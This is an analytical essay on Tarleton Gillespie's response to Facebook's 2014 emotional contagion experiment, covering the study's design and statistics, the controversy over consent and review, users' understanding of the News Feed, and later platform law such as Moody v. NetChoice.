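# Tarleton Gillespie on the 2014 Facebook emotional contagion experiment

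## The experiment and the dispute Gillespie joined

In June 2014 three researchers reported that Facebook had withheld emotional posts from hundreds of thousands of users for a week to see whether the users' own writing would change. It changed very slightly. By the end of the month the report had set off a public outcry, and on 4 July the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie responded with a blog post titled "Facebook's algorithm — why our assumptions are wrong, and our concerns are right".

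The News Feed (renamed Feed in 2022) was the list of friends' updates, photos and links that people saw when they opened Facebook. In 2013, Facebook said that about 1,500 posts were available to show a user at any one time. A ranking algorithm scored these posts to determine which appeared and in what order.

### What Facebook withheld

In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested for emotional contagion, the transfer of an emotional state from one person to another. Adam Kramer was a data scientist at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was Hancock's doctoral student when the experiment ran. Laboratory studies had found contagion between people who met face to face, but nobody had shown by experiment that it could happen through text alone, between people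 who were not addressing each other. There was also a popular worry about the opposite effect, that reading about friends' happiness makes people feel worse. Kramer later said Facebook was also concerned that gloomy posts might drive people off the site, a commercial motive the paper had left out.

The experiment ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 and included 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. It consisted of two parallel experiments, one that reduced the positive posts in people's feeds and one that reduced the negative posts. A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, which checks text against lists of words, classified a post as positive or negative if it contained even one listed word. Each time a user in the positivity-reduced group loaded the feed, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of that viewing, depending on the user's ID number.

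Each experiment had its own control group, whose members had posts removed from their feeds at random. The control groups had to be separate to match the share of posts removed in each experiment, because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% contained a negative one. Removing a tenth of the positive posts removes 4.68% of all posts from a feed, while removing a tenth of the negative posts removes 2.24%.

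By the same arithmetic, a user in the positivity-reduced group lost about 4.7% of posts on a given viewing at the 10% setting and about 42% at the 90% setting. In the negativity-reduced group, the loss ranged from about 2% to 20%. Kramer and colleagues do not report how many users were at each setting, but if the settings were evenly spread, the average person in the positivity-reduced group lost nearly a quarter of the feed each time it loaded.

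Gillespie described this as "excluding a handful of status updates", which is fair at the bottom of the range but a serious understatement at the top. The milder wording is partly justified because each omission applied to only one viewing. A missing post could appear the next time the feed loaded, and it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Private messages were unaffected. Still, someone at the 90% setting who relied on the News Feed for word of friends would have missed a great deal of good news that week. The understatement weakens Gillespie's own case, which is about a company holding back messages that people had entrusted to it.

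Gillespie's other figure was that the researchers altered the feeds of 310,000 users and used as many again as controls. This matches the paper's roughly 155,000 people per condition, because there were two treated groups. The four groups total about 620,000, and the remaining 68,000 or so of the 689,003 presumably posted nothing that week, which left the researchers nothing to measure. The relevant total depends on the objection. For an objection to tampering with emotions, 310,000 is about right. The control groups also had friends' posts withheld for the experiment, so an objection to that practice covers all 689,003.

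### What changed in people's writing

The researchers measured the share of each person's own words that were positive or negative over the week. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative words. Seeing fewer negative posts had the reverse effect.

| Posts withheld | Words counted | Change (percentage points) | t | Printed d | d implied by t |
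|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 | −5.63 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 2.71 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −5.51 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 2.19 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The effect was one fewer positive word per thousand. Participants wrote about 122 million words in total, or roughly 200 each, so this comes to one fewer positive word for every five people. The analysis gave more weight to users who had more posts omitted from their feeds, so the estimate already reflects heavier treatment more than lighter treatment.

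The column headed d lists Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the spread among individuals. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, and the largest value here is a tenth of that. The value printed for the rise in negative words, 0.001, looks like a mistake. With two groups of equal size, d is about twice t divided by the square root of the number of people. That formula reproduces the other three values but gives 0.01 for this one. The discrepancy matters a little because Kramer and colleagues used 0.001 in their discussion, arguing that even so small an effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day at Facebook's scale in early 2013. In the bottom row, a t of 2.19 corresponds to a probability of about 0.03, but the paper prints "P < 0.003".

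None of this undoes the main finding. With 155,000 people in each group, the two larger effects are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the groups had not differed in the week before the experiment. The two smaller effects are less certain, and the paper's answer to one objection depends on them. The same word list sorted the posts in the feed and scored what people wrote, so users who merely repeated their friends' vocabulary would have been counted as catching their friends' emotions. Kramer and colleagues reasonably reply that repetition cannot explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words.

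A larger effect, on how much people wrote, got less attention. People whose feeds lost positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, and people whose feeds lost negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. Meyer (2014), in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*, a running account for The Atlantic, noted that this was useful to Facebook, which now knew of at least one thing it could change to make people post more.

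### Posted words and felt moods

The paper bases its claim about emotions on evidence about words. The two don't always match, partly because the software counts words crudely. Meyer relayed an example from John Grohol, founder of the website Psych Central, in which the software counts a positive word in "I am not happy." Van Ryn (2014), in *Facebook emotions can be 'viral' but aren't very contagious, study finds*, also raised the problem of sarcasm, using the example "I would love you to be quiet."

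Errors of that kind should affect treated users and controls about equally, so they are more likely to obscure a difference between the groups than to create one. The harder problem is that people choose what to post. Someone whose friends all seem to be having a bad week may keep quiet about a promotion out of tact, without feeling any worse. Later research supports this concern. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) compared the emotion words of 515 Facebook users with how they rated their own feelings, and found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2, which means the words account for at most about 4% of the variation in reported feeling. Speech seems to be no better a guide. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on a study that recorded people talking through the day and found no link between their emotion words and their mood.

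The experiment established that changing the feed changed what people wrote. The average mood of this very large group may also have shifted slightly, even though the link between words and feelings is weak across individuals. But because that link is weak, a word count can't establish whether mood shifted or by how much.

### Consent, review and apology

The paper went online on 2 June and drew little attention for most of the month. Van Ryn's article the next day was mostly about how small the effect was, and mentioned only in passing that users accept such experiments under the terms of service. The anger came in the last days of June, after Slate and The Atlantic picked up the story. In *Bit by Bit*, his textbook on digital research, the sociologist Matthew Salganik reduces that anger to two complaints, that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no outside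 body had reviewed the study's ethics.

Kramer and colleagues relied on Facebook's Data Use Policy for consent. Everyone accepts the policy when opening an account, and they wrote that this amounted to "informed consent for this research". Reporters soon found that the version in force in January 2012 did not contain the word "research", which Facebook added in May, four months after the experiment. *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014) quotes the company's reply that any suggestion of research without permission was "complete fiction", since companies use customers' information to improve their services whatever word the policy uses. That may well justify ordinary product testing, but it is a poor defence of informed consent. The American Psychological Association's code, which Meyer quotes, calls for language that participants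 can reasonably understand and, where a study has to conceal its purpose, an explanation afterwards. Kramer and colleagues' paper mentions no such explanation.

American universities have Institutional Review Boards (IRBs), committees that examine research on human subjects. Cornell's board decided that it had nothing to review, on the grounds that Facebook had run the experiment independently and Hancock had seen only results, never users' data. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, compared the various accounts in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), and they are hard to reconcile. Cornell said its researchers took part only in "initial discussions", analysis of the results and writing. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research, and Kramer alone with analysing the data. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who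 edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), understood from the researchers that Cornell's board had approved the work as a "pre-existing dataset", and thought it wrong to second-guess an IRB. But people who help to design an experiment are not, in any ordinary sense, working on data that already existed. "Initial discussions" and "designed research" may describe the same few conversations, but the public statements don't settle this.

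In an *Editorial Expression of Concern* (2014), PNAS editor-in-chief Inder Verma noted that the journal requires authors to follow the Common Rule, the federal policy that protects research subjects. Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the rule when collecting the data, and the rule did not stop the Cornell authors from using what Facebook had collected. Verma stood by the decision to publish but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

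Kramer and Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, both made carefully worded apologies, but neither apologised for withholding the posts. Kramer's statement, which FutureFive's *Facebook fights back with official response to 'emotional' study* (2014) printed in full, said that he and his co-authors were sorry "for the way the paper described the research and any anxiety it caused". He described the intervention mildly, as "very minimally deprioritizing a small percentage of content", a phrase that fits the 90% setting no better than Gillespie's "handful" does. Kell's *Facebook's Sandberg sorta apologizes for news-feed experiment* (2014) reported that Sandberg said a few days later that the experiment was "poorly communicated" and apologised for the communication.

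*Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reproduces the results of a Guardian poll on the study: 61% of respondents were surprised to learn of it, 84% had lost trust in Facebook and 66% were thinking of closing their accounts. The respondents were Guardian readers who chose to answer, and angry people are more likely to respond, so the poll is a sign that the reaction was strong but doesn't show how Facebook's users in general felt.

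### Gillespie's entry

Many people had already joined the argument by the time Gillespie wrote. *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014), Grimmelmann's list of documents and commentary on the affair, eventually passed a hundred entries. In most of the early ones, writers argued about consent, review and method, while the study's defenders replied that Facebook curates everyone's feed anyway.

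*Facebook's algorithm*, which Gillespie published on the scholarly blog Culture Digitally, begins with his reasons to stay out of the dispute. Cornell was his home institution, and one of the study's authors, whom he did not name, was a colleague and friend. Gillespie was also a visiting scholar at Microsoft Research, part of another large technology company, though he did no data science there. He therefore left the study's ethics and methods to others.

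Gillespie does not criticize the researchers harshly in the post, and a reader might suspect that this restriction let his friend off lightly. It also makes his argument independent of most of the disputes above. The argument would hold even if Cornell's board had approved every detail and no user's mood had changed, because it depends only on the fact that Facebook was choosing which of people's messages their friends would see, which it did every day, with or without an experiment.

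Gillespie argues that people were used to services that deliver messages and services that select material to hold an audience, but Facebook had become different from both by selecting from its users' messages to make an engaging product. In his account, the outcry drew on expectations left over from the older services, which Facebook had encouraged by presenting itself as simply a way to keep up with friends. Those expectations were mistaken, but people had good reason to be uneasy about an arrangement in which "the content is ours but the selection is theirs".

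## What users believed about the feed, and whether the outrage was naive

Written out in steps, the defenders' reply that Facebook curates everyone's feed anyway runs like this:

1. Facebook always constructs the feed, showing some of the posts a user could see and leaving out the rest.
2. The experiment was one more construction of the same kind.
3. The people who objected did not know this.
4. Their objection therefore comes from ignorance, and nobody needs to take it seriously.

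In his Culture Digitally post, Gillespie lists four versions of that reply. One adds that the company has a right to curate, another that it probably sorts by emotion already, a third that it has to run A/B tests (comparisons in which users randomly get different versions of a service) to learn how to curate well, and a fourth simply that people should get over it.

Gillespie calls these defenses "not entirely consistent with each other" but doesn't say where they conflict. The most likely conflict is between the claims that Facebook already sorted posts by emotion and that it needed to test what emotional posts do to people. The first implies that the experiment was nothing new, and the second that Facebook was trying something new on people. A defender could just about hold both, since a company can sort posts by emotion without knowing the effect. Those who cite a right or a business need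 also accept that Facebook owes people a justification, while those who say "get over it" deny this.

In 2014, the sociologist Jenny Davis argued on The Society Pages that Facebook "was already manipulating your emotions" through its design, which had a Like button but no dislike button. Defenders of the experiment could make the same point, but Davis offered it as a reason to look harder at the company.

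### A defender changes his mind

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, in *In defense of Facebook* (2014), made the fullest case that the experiment was ordinary. He called the feed "a completely contrived environment" and argued that Facebook has to select what appears in it, because showing everything friends do would overwhelm people and a random sample would bore them. He wrote that big web companies run dozens to thousands of randomised experiments a day, mostly to raise revenue, and that basic science is a better motive. He also warned that punishing Facebook for publishing its results would encourage it to keep them private.

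Yarkoni was at first "pretty sure" that most people, including those complaining on Twitter, already knew that Facebook constantly altered what they saw, so their anger puzzled him. After two days of reading reactions, he withdrew the claim. In *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, he wrote that a surprisingly large number of people had clearly been unaware that companies run experiments on their customers.

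He reversed his belief about the objectors but stood by most of the rest of his defence, which suggests that it never depended much on their ignorance. His case rested on the claim that the experiment was routine and harmless. Even the reader's comment he quoted as a telling sign of ignorance is mainly a complaint that corporations can do things to people without their consent, and someone who knew all about A/B testing could have written it.

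### How Facebook ordered posts

Whether the experiment was "one more construction" depends on how the usual construction worked. In 2010 Facebook presented a simplified formula, which went by the name EdgeRank. Each action attached to a post, such as publishing it or commenting on it, was an "edge", and each edge had a score:

score = affinity × content weight × time decay

Affinity measures how close the user is to the person who acted. Content weight depends on the type of action or material, and the time decay factor shrinks as the edge gets older. A post's score is the sum of its edges. The Next Web (2011) explained these three factors to readers who wondered why friends never saw some of their updates.

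Suppose a user has two posts waiting, each with a single edge. The numbers are invented.

| Post | Affinity | Content weight | Time decay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister's photo, ten hours old | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Former colleague's update, ten minutes old | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The colleague's update would come first in a chronological feed, but the sister's photo scores three times as high, so the ranked feed shows it first. A user who stops scrolling early will miss the colleague's news.

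Facebook had dropped EdgeRank before the experiment took place. Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager for News Feed ranking, gave an interview for MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* in August 2013. By then the company had not used the word "EdgeRank" internally for about two and a half years. A machine-learning model with as many as 100,000 weights had replaced it. For every post, the model estimated how likely the user was to like it and how likely to hide it. It still used affinity, weight and decay, along with a great many other factors.

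In July 2014 Gillespie, who studied platforms for a living, was still calling the algorithm "EdgeRank," a name more than three years out of date. The slip doesn't weaken his argument, because the factors he names (how recent a post is, how often the user interacts with the friend, how popular the friend is) are close to ones that Backstrom described.

### Was it one more ranking factor?

The defenders have a point about the arithmetic. Randomly omitting emotional posts works like adding a fourth term to the formula, equal to either one or zero. Gillespie himself writes that it was easy to "factor in" a count of happy or sad words, but the researchers used no count and left each omission to chance. If the sister had captioned her photo "so happy", a user at the 90% setting would have missed it in about nine of every ten loadings, whether its score was 0.6 or 600.

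Facebook chooses the ordinary terms for its own profit, but they are all guesses about what this particular user will want to look at. The random term has nothing to do with what the user wants.

Every A/B test of the feed overrides the normal ranking for some randomly chosen people, as a defender can point out, and Facebook had run such tests openly. Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* reported Backstrom's account of a test that showed one person's posts in time order regardless of their scores, which reduced engagement. But that test tried out a feature Facebook might have offered to everyone, and it is hard to imagine the company launching a feed that discards cheerful posts at random. The distinction isn't absolute, since Facebook's worry about gloomy posts was partly commercial and what it learned could have shaped later rankings. Still, "one more construction" describes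 how the experiment worked much better than it describes its purpose.

Gillespie's own objection to the comparison is that the experiment withheld posts. He distinguishes this from A/B tests of the site's design and from a Facebook study that added political information to see whether more people would vote. Yarkoni, by contrast, stresses that Facebook only removed messages and added nothing to provoke a feeling, and cites research on voter turnout as evidence of a far more consequential manipulation.

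Yarkoni and Gillespie disagree because they are looking at different people. Yarkoni is persuasive about the effect on readers, whose own writing changed very little. Gillespie is thinking of the friend whose message Facebook didn't pass on, and a small effect on the reader doesn't answer that concern.

Gillespie grants that Facebook constructs the feed and that many users don't know it. He accepts only part of the claim that the experiment was more of the same, and he rejects the dismissal of the outrage as naive. He is right to reject it, because it applies only to people who mistakenly believed that the researchers had spoiled an otherwise untouched feed. Someone who learns that Facebook leaves out friends' posts every day can reasonably object to that as well, even if the practice is years old.

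### Degrees of knowing

Gillespie also thinks "ignorant" is too crude a word for what users believed. Some thought Facebook delivered every post. Others knew Facebook selected posts but had no idea how. Many knew about the selection but didn't think about it while scrolling, and many wrongly thought they understood the criteria. He offers no figures, but other researchers had already begun collecting some.

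For *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. According to Social Science Space, the study ran from April to November 2013, so the outcry in summer 2014 can't have influenced the first interviews. The researchers asked participants whether a public post by an imaginary friend called Sarah would appear in their feeds. Twenty-five people, or 62.5%, did not know that Facebook filtered anything. When they missed a post, they put it down to scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

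Most of the 15 who knew about the filter had worked it out for themselves, usually by noticing that some friends appeared far more than others. Only three had learned about it from outside sources such as other people or the news. People who had been on Facebook longer were no more likely to know, though everyone who opened Facebook more than 20 times a day knew.

The researchers then showed each person two columns, one with everything their friends had posted over a week or less and one with what had reached the feed. Seven had wrongly assumed that people missing from their feeds didn't post, and the paper takes its title from someone who had taken a friend's silence to mean they weren't close. Nineteen of the 40 were dissatisfied or angry, including some who had already known about the filtering. Nine said it wasn't Facebook's place to decide what they saw.

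By the end of the session, most of them had calmed down, and 21 had come to appreciate the filter, often because the hidden posts were things like birthday wishes between other people. Of the 30 who answered a follow-up two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before and six were less satisfied. One participant had left Facebook because she felt the company had lied to her.

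Defenders can fairly cite this, since most people accepted the filter once they understood it. But these people had seen exactly what was missing, and the researchers had invited them to rearrange it, which is much more than Facebook had offered. They were also angry about everyday ranking, months before anyone outside had heard of the experiment, which supports Gillespie's view that the experiment brought out a discomfort with the feed itself. The 62.5% is a rough number. Even if the 40 had been a random sample, which they weren't, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 76%.

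Eslami and colleagues also cite users who were confident but wrong. Some blocked new mothers because they thought the women posted too many baby pictures, when the pictures appeared so often because other users liked them. Researchers call such informal beliefs about how a system works folk theories. *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, a later paper on interviews with 40 Facebook users, lists ten folk theories and reports that users made plans based on their own.

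Jeffrey Hancock, who co-wrote the contagion study, later studied what users believe about their feeds. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for the News Feed and Twitter from 3,375 people, then used two further studies of about 1,500 people each to group the metaphors. They found four folk theories: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box. Only the transparent platform sounds much like what the naive user in the defenders' argument would believe. People who think of the feed as a corporate black box presumably suspect that the company is doing something to it that they can't see.

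### Hostile without surprise

The best evidence about the outcry comes from Hallinan and colleagues, who read 2,790 comments on 20 news articles about the experiment and sorted them into four themes. Under "Living in a lab", people were shocked that Facebook experimented on users at all. Under "Manipulation anxieties", many seemed not to have known that Facebook selected posts, and were upset about the algorithm as well as the experiment. These commenters partly fit the defenders' view that the outrage was naive. But one of them worried about the friends whose news had gone missing, a concern that doesn't depend on misunderstanding how the feed works.

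The commenters under "Wake up, sheeple" weren't surprised, but they were still hostile to Facebook, so ignorance can't explain their hostility. They are awkward allies for Gillespie, however, because many said they didn't use Facebook, and they tended to blame the outraged users for failing to see the obvious, with the same contempt for the naive that the defenders showed.

Commenters under "No big deal" support the defenders' view. They knew about A/B testing and ranking, saw nothing wrong, and thought the public needed educating. So people who understood the feed disagreed with each other. Hallinan and colleagues describe the themes without counting the comments in each, and people who comment on news sites aren't typical of Facebook's users, so we can't tell from their study how common each attitude was.

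### What people know now

Four years after the outcry, Fortune (2018) reported a Pew Research Center survey in which 53% of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand well why some posts appeared in their feed and others didn't. Only 14% said they understood it very well.

Basic awareness is now much more common, at least in Britain. In 2024, 85% of internet users said they knew that algorithms tailor what they see, up from 81% a year earlier, according to the *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025) from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. This isn't directly comparable with the 37.5% in Illinois, because Ofcom asked people whether they were aware, while Eslami and colleagues checked. Awareness may also differ in other countries. Chung and Wihbey (2024) surveyed four countries and found the most knowledge of algorithms in the United States, followed by the United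 Kingdom, Mexico and South Korea.

Many people still fit Gillespie's other grades of awareness. In an October 2025 survey of 2,000 people in the UK for Cybersmile's *Forced Feed* (2026), part of a campaign for more user control, 40% said they did not understand social media algorithms and only 36% felt in control of what they saw. The Lisbon Council cites a 2025 survey of 3,351 people in five EU countries, 42% of whom said they didn't notice algorithms shaping their feeds.

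*When knowing more means doing less* reports a May 2025 survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those who knew more about algorithms thought social media content less reliable and worried more about seeing only one side of things, the opposite of what one would expect if the outrage had been mere ignorance. They were also less inclined to correct misinformation, whereas Chung and Wihbey had found that more knowledgeable people were more inclined to act against it. The sample came from an online panel, and a correlation can't show that knowledge caused the worry. The respondents' concerns were also about accuracy and variety, which is different from being upset about missing a friend's post.

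## Conduit, content producer and the curated feed

Ignorance explains only part of the anger, and Gillespie attributes the rest to what people had learned to expect from older media. His Culture Digitally post divides those media into two kinds. A "trusted interpersonal information conduit", such as the post office or a telephone company, carries messages between people. Customers pay for delivery and expect the company not to interfere with the message. A content producer, such as a television network or a film studio, makes or chooses material to hold an audience, whose members pay for it or watch advertisements in return.

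Gillespie argues that Facebook had become a third category, distinct from both conduits and content producers. On Facebook, he writes, "all comes in, but only some comes out." It takes in messages as a conduit does, then uses them as raw material for a feed it wants people to keep reading.

| | Conduit | Content producer | Third category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Post office | Television sitcom | News Feed |
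| Whose content? | The customers' | The producer's | The users' |
| What does the company sell? | Delivery | Entertainment | An engaging selection of users' posts |
| Who selects? | Nobody, once the sender has posted the letter | The producer | The company, through its ranking algorithm |
| What do people expect? | Every message arrives | The material will try to move them | In many cases, that every message arrives |

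### The argument

Gillespie's case against the defenders has four premises:

1. People expect a conduit to deliver everything they give it.
2. They accept that a producer will play on their emotions.
3. Facebook collects posts like a conduit and presents them like a producer.
4. Facebook still describes itself as though it merely delivered them.

If all four premises are true, Facebook's own conduct gave people reason to feel betrayed. The fourth matters most for blame. Without it, people would just have misunderstood an unfamiliar kind of service, and Facebook's defenders could fairly tell them to learn how it worked.

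Gillespie supports the first two premises with two examples. Nobody minds that a sitcom tries to be funny, or that the network might show focus groups two endings to find out which is funnier. But people would be outraged if the post office delivered only some of their letters to give them "the most emotionally engaging mail experience".

Unlike the discarded ending, a withheld letter has an addressee. The writer thinks it arrived, and the recipient thinks nobody wrote. Suppose the post office holds back a dull letter in which a cousin mentions that she is moving house. The recipient doesn't reply, the cousin takes this for indifference, and neither can find out what happened. The rest of the mail being more fun to read doesn't make up for this. Something similar happened to the participant in Eslami and colleagues' study who took a friend's missing posts as a sign that they weren't close.

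Gillespie also imagines Facebook promising "the BEST of what your friends have to say". Users might then have to accept that the company designs, tests and improves its selection, much as they accept the use of focus groups for sitcoms. An honest label like this would have answered much of the general unease about the feed, but it would not have covered the contagion experiment, because the researchers dropped happy or sad posts at random, however good they were.

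### Facebook's part in the confusion

Gillespie calls Facebook "complicit in this confusion" because it often presented itself as a conduit and was "oblique" about its curation. His post quotes no advertisement or company statement as evidence. Gillespie (2018) gives more evidence in *Custodians of the Internet*, his book on how platforms police what people post. He describes companies that put friends and their posts at the front of the site while playing down how they sort them, and he recalls Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, insisting in 2016 that Facebook was not a "media company". The legal scholars Chander and Krishnamurthy (2018) found that platforms across the industry similarly claimed to pass along users' speech "without editorial input".

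Zuckerberg's remark came two years after the outcry, so it can't have shaped anyone's expectations in 2014. Denying that Facebook is a producer is also not quite the same as claiming that it is a conduit. Facebook had discussed EdgeRank and its successor in public, so "oblique" is fair but "secretive" would not be. To judge by the Illinois study, though, the explanations seem to have reached few ordinary users, and many thought the feed was a running list of their friends' posts.

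### Withholding, adding and redesigning

Gillespie's concern for the sender explains why he separates withholding posts from redesigning the page or adding political information. He puts studies that only observe users in the same category as redesigns, but he groups the contagion experiment with another Facebook study that manipulated feeds to measure the power of social ties. A new page design is like a repainted post office, and the political information is like an extra leaflet in the mailbag; in both cases, all the letters still arrive.

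Adding items to a feed or redesigning it can also keep a user from seeing a friend's post, because few people read the feed to the end. If a user stops after 20 items, a notice at the top pushes the twentieth post out of sight, and a layout with bigger pictures might push out three more. But this is a side effect, and the posts are still there a little further down. In the contagion experiment, the researchers chose posts because of the words in them and removed them from that viewing altogether.

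### Spam filters, letters pages and feeds in time order

Gillespie wrote that people expect a conduit "not to curate or even monitor" what it carries, but conduits can evidently select without losing trust if they do it on the recipient's behalf and let the recipient see what they held back. Email companies scan messages for spam and hold some back, yet hardly anyone feels betrayed. The filter acts for the recipient, against senders the recipient doesn't want to hear from, and it usually puts what it catches in a folder that the recipient can check. When it catches a job offer by mistake, people complain much as they would about lost post.

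A newspaper's letters page is a harder case for Gillespie. Readers write the letters without pay, and an editor prints a few that make lively reading. This is very nearly his third category, and it existed long before Facebook, which he calls "different than anything before". His claim that the *quiet* curation was new is stronger. People who write to a newspaper know that it may not print their letter, and they are addressing the editor or the public, whereas a Facebook user is usually addressing friends. If Facebook had openly promoted the News Feed as the best of what friends say, it would have been a sort of letters page.

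A feed that lists every friend's posts with the newest first counts as a conduit, though not a perfectly neutral one. Friends who post constantly crowd out those who seldom do, and overnight posts are pushed down the feed by morning. But anyone who misses a post in such a feed has not scrolled far enough or visited often enough. The unaware users in Illinois wrongly believed the same was true of the News Feed.

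### How far the postal comparison goes

During the experiment, posts omitted from the feed stayed on their authors' pages, and private messages still went through. A closer comparison would be a post office that keeps all the letters on open shelves and brings a selection to the door. A writer for The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, similarly separates hosting what people post from recommending some of it in a feed. The writer thinks the case for treating platforms as common carriers, which must serve all customers alike, is strongest for hosting. Facebook hosted everything, so on that view it did most of what a conduit should.

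A letter also has a named recipient. Gillespie notes that a Facebook post may be for one person, a list of friends, or any user who might want to find it, and a post for anyone is more like a poster than a letter.

Posts left out of the News Feed were still available on friends' pages, but that was little use to someone who didn't know there was anything to look for. Much of the point of the feed was to save people from checking every friend's page. Facebook withheld only notice of the posts, which is less serious than stealing mail, but the practical difference was small for a user who relied on the feed that week.

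The real post office was never as pure a conduit as the one Gillespie describes. In the United States, the Post Office Act of 1792 set much lower postage for newspapers than for letters, and the Comstock Act of 1873 banned obscene material and contraceptives from the mail. In *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could keep lottery circulars out of the mail, but held that officials needed a warrant to open a sealed letter.

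These rules favoured some kinds of mail and excluded others, but Congress made them in public, applied them to whole classes of material, and wasn't trying to make the post more entertaining. Gillespie's imaginary post office is outrageous because it secretly sorts each person's letters to keep them interested. In a later law review article, *Platforms Are Not Intermediaries* (2018), Gillespie concedes that even internet providers that served as "mere conduits" influenced what people did through them.

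### Hancock's emails

Jeffrey Hancock, who co-authored the experiment, took up Gillespie's argument ten days after the post, at a Microsoft panel on research ethics on 14 July 2014. The Social Media Collective's *MSR Faculty Summit 2014 Ethics Panel Recap* includes a transcript. Hancock had received a couple of hundred emails from around the world. One very common response from Facebook users was "How dare you manipulate my news feed!" Citing Gillespie, he said that people have metaphors for the postal service and the newsroom, but no stable metaphor for the feed. His correspondents seemed to think of it as "an objective window into their social world".

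Other users told Hancock how much they depended on the feed. He gave the example of someone who, without it, might not have known that a good friend's father had died. For that person, finding the post on the friend's own page would have been a poor substitute.

People who write to a researcher in anger aren't typical users. The explanation was also convenient for Hancock, since it moved attention from what the researchers had done to how people pictured the feed. He wondered whether users needed to be educated about the feed. Gillespie had put more of the responsibility on Facebook.

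Many people also asked Hancock why this study had caused such a controversy when similar ones hadn't. He thought it had violated people's sense of autonomy and that "emotions are special". His answer partly competes with Gillespie's explanation. If people had objected only to withheld messages, the earlier study that manipulated feeds to measure social ties should have caused a comparable outcry. Gillespie leaves some room for Hancock's view when he suggests that people may "latch onto specific incidents" because of a deeper discomfort. Gillespie's categories help explain why people disliked the feed once they looked at it closely, but the study's emotional subject is probably a better explanation of why so many looked in June 2014.

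### Gillespie's hybrids

By 2018 Gillespie was applying the distinction to social media platforms in general. *Platforms Are Not Intermediaries* repeats much of the 2014 passage almost word for word, but calls the third category a "hybrid" and uses it to propose a change in the law. Section 230, a 1996 American statute, protects online services from liability for what their users say, and lets them remove material without losing that protection. Gillespie suggests that a platform should keep the protection when it simply delivers what friends and followers say, but become more liable for what it assembles when it selects posts to improve the experience and keep people on the site.

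Gillespie gives two tests for when a platform stops merely delivering content. In one passage, it does so by doing anything except listing posts in reverse chronological order, even letting people tag or search them. In the proposal itself, judging what is relevant to a search doesn't count, but selecting posts to hold people's attention does. The first test would make almost any site with a search box a hybrid. The second is more useful, and it also handles the spam filter better than his 2014 definition did.

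In both 2018 works Gillespie argues that every platform has to moderate, that is, to restrict or remove posts that break its rules. A site without rules, he writes in the article, would probably fill up with hate and pornography until people abandoned it. He calls moderation "the essence of platforms" and the commodity they offer. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument, because if no social platform could survive as a pure conduit, the service people thought Facebook was offering had never been possible. The difficulty shrinks if we separate removing abuse from choosing among harmless posts, since a site could ban harassment and still deliver everything else. Gillespie doesn't rely on that distinction in 2018. He treats removal, recommendation and curation as levers a company uses together to produce the feed it wants.

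### The feed as an edited page

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged them, arguing that a feed is the platform's own expression, an edited compilation of other people's speech. This argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that Facebook merely delivers what friends say.

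In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. But the majority treated Facebook's main feed, at least where the company applies its content rules, as an expressive product comparable to a newspaper's opinion page. Users write the individual messages, but "the larger offering is the platform's". The Court saw this division of labour, which Gillespie had described as a cause of discomfort, as editorial activity that the First Amendment protects from government interference. The two views are compatible, because a company can have a constitutional right to select posts and still mislead its users about doing so.

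Some critics reject the comparison with newspapers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Pitfalls of Platform Analogies* argues that it has "superficial appeal" but that platforms have a different relationship to the content they publish. The majority in *Moody* did not think it mattered whether anyone would mistake a user's views for Facebook's. It pointed out that the Court had protected cable operators' choice of channels even though there was little risk that viewers would mistake the channels' views for the operators'.

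The U.S. Supreme Court also suggested that curating a feed may be expressive while transmitting direct messages may not be. A company could then be an editor in one service and a conduit in another, which fits Gillespie's categories well if they describe services rather than whole companies. The Texas law exempted email providers, and the Court left open how far the two laws reached services such as Gmail.

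In a footnote, the majority declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond only to user behavior, without applying any content standards. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, reads the decision as protecting only platforms' enforcement of their content guidelines. In a 2026 law student note, *TikTok After Moody*, Zhao reports that at least ten attorneys general had defeated TikTok's motions to dismiss their lawsuits, and that some of the judges relied on the footnote.

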